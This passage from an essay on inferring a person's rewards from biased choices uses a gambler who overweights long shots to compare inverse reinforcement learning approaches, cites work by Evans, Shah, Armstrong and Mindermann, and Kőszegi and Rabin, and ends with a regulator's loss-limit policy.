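The bracket is 7 both when g = 10 and l = 1 and when g = 13 and l = 2, so he accepts the bet equally often in both cases. But with the true probabilities, the bet is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 in the first case and 0.1 × 13 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.5 in the second. A helper who wanted to correct his weighting should let him take the bet in the first case and stop him in the second.

More data would help here. If the same prizes came with even chances, both results would get the same weight, and the gambler would accept more often with g = 13 and l = 2. This works because the analyst knows the weighting function and assumes that g and l don't change with the odds.

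In the closest recent work, *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), software learned rewards from simulated users' comparisons between a robot's possible movements among pedestrians. The users judged each movement by its range of possible results, including rare collisions. Some maximised expected utility, some had parameters based on Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, and some had stronger biases.

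When the users followed prospect theory, a learner that assumed expected utility kept making poor choices however many comparisons it received. A learner that assumed prospect theory, and estimated its parameters along with the reward, improved steadily. When the users maximised expected utility, the simpler expected-utility learner did better. Assuming the wrong planner can therefore distort the inferred reward. But the users came from the same family of models that the successful learner assumed, and each comparison was a single choice, so the experiment does not cover naive planning or show that the reward is identifiable.

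What the analyst can recover also depends on what she assumes about learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still finding out what he likes. If the observer assumes only that his average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero, she can learn which action is best for him but has no guarantee of learning how much better it is. She can recover his rewards, apart from an added constant, if she assumes that his choices follow the exponential formula above, with reward estimates that converge to the truth.

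A known bias can even make a person's values easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole whichever of two prizes beyond it he prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize he likes more, which reveals his preference. Similarly, a gambler who overweights small probabilities and accepts long shots can show which prizes attract him, while a cautious expected-utility agent who refuses every bet shows much less.

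### Assumptions that narrow the choice

#### A fixed list of biases

An analyst can list the biases she thinks people have and work out which combination of bias and reward best explains their observed choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for people choosing where to eat. Its model assigns probabilities to a person's preferences, beliefs and strength of discounting, to how noisy his choices are, and to whether he is naive, sophisticated or time-consistent, then updates them all together.

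In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop on two occasions and at a vegetarian café on a third. A model that allows for time inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café, because it can attribute the doughnut visits to temptation when he passes close by. A model without time inconsistency concludes that he prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. People reason similarly to the first model. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain a detour or change of course like this, the participants rated explanations involving temptation highest.

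Given some natural starting assumptions, the same method would favour the weighting account in the casino. Suppose the analyst's reward account allows any round-by-round reward and spreads its probability evenly over all 32,768 possible sets of choices. The gambler's actual rule then has a probability of about 0.00003 under that account. If its probability under the weighting account is only 0.1, the record favours weighting by more than 3,000 to 1. An analyst who expects most people's rewards to smoothly favour getting back to even would find a much smaller difference between the two accounts. The method also cannot lower the probability of the sign-reversed weighter relative to the ordinary one, so the analyst has to leave him off the list of candidates she considers.

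The conclusion may also be wrong if the list omits the correct explanation of the behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. An analyst who could explain this only by excessive discounting might conclude that he enjoys writing through the night. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, though better models reduced the errors.

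#### Learning the biases from known rewards

Shah and colleagues try to learn the planner from data instead. They observe a person on tasks where they know his reward, train a neural network to imitate how he plans, and then use the network to infer his rewards on other tasks. This requires him to plan the same way on both sets of tasks, and they acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

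Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned so imprecisely that an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better. For the gambler, the analyst can more easily assume the form of prospect theory and estimate only α, δ and λ from lotteries with money prizes, as Nabil did with his students. This approach assumes that people want money when they choose lotteries and that they weight probabilities the same way at the gambling table.

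Shah and colleagues also try to manage without known rewards by assuming that the person is close to optimal. This excludes the sign-reversed pairs, since someone who reliably gets the least of what he wants is as far from optimal as possible. In a single casino, however, there is always a round-by-round reward under which the gambler is perfectly optimal, so an analyst who makes this assumption before looking at the record has largely decided in favour of the reward account.

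#### Judgements about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about what another person wants and when that person is being irrational.

One of their suggestions is to look at how a decision comes about. Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in poker. She might call because she estimates from the cards that her chance of winning is above a half. Or she might judge from Bob's manner that he will probably win, and call because she wants to flatter him. The action is the same, but her reasoning differs and suggests opposite rewards. Similar evidence for the gambler might be whether he thinks about a big win or about getting back to even. The analyst would still have to assume that these thoughts mean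 what they appear to mean.

She could also ask him which rules he wants his choices to follow. Nielsen's *When Choices Are Mistakes* reports an experiment in which people said which axioms of choice they wanted to satisfy, chose between lotteries, and then could reconsider any conflicts between the two. Many wanted to follow the axioms and changed their choices to fit. If the gambler revised his common-ratio choices in this way, she would have reason to treat his probability weighting as a mistake by his own standards. But the revision is also behaviour, and giving his considered answer more authority than his first one is a normative assumption. I think it is a good assumption, though someone might revise his choices only because an experimenter had drawn attention to them.

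#### Bets that expose a mistake

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, start with assumptions so weak that it would be strange to reject them. They have a person bet on his own future choice. For the gambler, the analyst could offer ten cents before the first flip and let him choose whether to receive it if he loses and leaves or if he loses and plays on. The sum is too small to change what he does later. The naive weighter chooses to be paid for leaving, but after losing he plays on and gets nothing, whereas the time-consistent agent chooses to be paid for playing on and collects after a loss.

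This improves on asking for his plan, because a man who only wants to sound prudent now has to pay to do so. Anyone who claims that the naive gambler made no mistake has to say that he prefers to have money attached to an option he will not take. Kőszegi and Rabin would then look for a theory of the mistake that also explains his behaviour elsewhere, and use it to work out his preferences.

The method can fail when a person's later choice is partly random, which matters for real gamblers. He may bet on the option he hopes to choose, to give himself a reason to choose it. A losing bet then doesn't prove that he held a false belief, and Kőszegi and Rabin say they found no way to elicit beliefs in such cases.

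Even when someone has clearly made a mistake, a helper may not know what to do. Their example is a woman who expects and wants to give birth without anaesthetic, but asks for it during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to her welfare if she had failed to imagine the pain, but her earlier choice is the better guide if she lacked the self-control to carry out a plan she still endorses. The same difficulty arises with the gambler who stays after a loss, because he may have misjudged how much getting back to even would matter to him, in which case his plan to leave was the mistake.

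### Opposite advice from one record

Suppose a regulator has the gambler's record and is considering a rule that makes the casino send him home as soon as he is $10 behind. Under the weighting account, he keeps playing after winning the first flip, as he would without the limit, but he can no longer chase a loss. He finishes $30 up with probability 1/8, $10 up with probability 1/4 and $10 down with probability 5/8. The time-consistent agent with the matching reward on final winnings stays at home, because the limit removes the chance to recover from a loss, which was his reason for gambling.

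Whether the limit helps depends on the pair the regulator accepts, and also on what she counts as the gambler's good:

| Account and standard | Evening without the limit | Evening with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting account: average money | 0 | 0 |
| Weighting account: v(x) with true probabilities | −0.339 | −0.333 |
| Weighting account: v(x) with decision weights, as he judges on arrival | −0.710 | 0.100 |
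| Reward account: the matching reward | 0.278 | 0 |

(The units differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row mean anything. Staying at home is worth 0 in every row.)

A regulator who accepts the reward account should leave the gambler alone. If she accepts the weighting account, she has a strong case for the limit only if she judges by his preferences on arrival, including his fondness for long shots. If she treats that fondness as a bias and keeps only v(x), the limit barely helps, and he would do better not to enter. If she counts only money, a fair casino does him no harm with or without the limit, and a real one, with odds against him, costs him less the less he plays. In Heimer and colleagues' experiment, people who stated total limits after one round still chose loss-exit limits, whether they had just won or lost, which gives some support to judging by the plan.

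Leaving the gambler alone also requires an assumption that his choices can't confirm. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, point out that a person's well-being may depend on which options he has, as well as on the one he chooses. Someone might always give when asked for money and still be happier if nobody asked. A perfectly rational gambler could likewise enter every casino he passes and wish there were none. His choices within each set of options cannot rule this out, so a regulator who leaves him alone is assuming he has no such wish.

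A regulator who cannot decide between the accounts could have each gambler choose his own limits on arrival and then hold him to them. The limits would have to cover leaving early as well as staying late. The time-consistent agent would choose the rule he already planned to follow and be no worse off, unless something unexpected happened during the evening. The naive weighter would choose his loss-exit plan and have an evening worth 0.337 by his preferences on arrival. Kőszegi and Rabin warn in their 2008 chapter that policies that help people who make one kind of mistake, without harming rational people, may still harm people who make other mistakes. One example here would be a gambler who plans to quit after a small loss because he cannot yet imagine how much he will want to stay.
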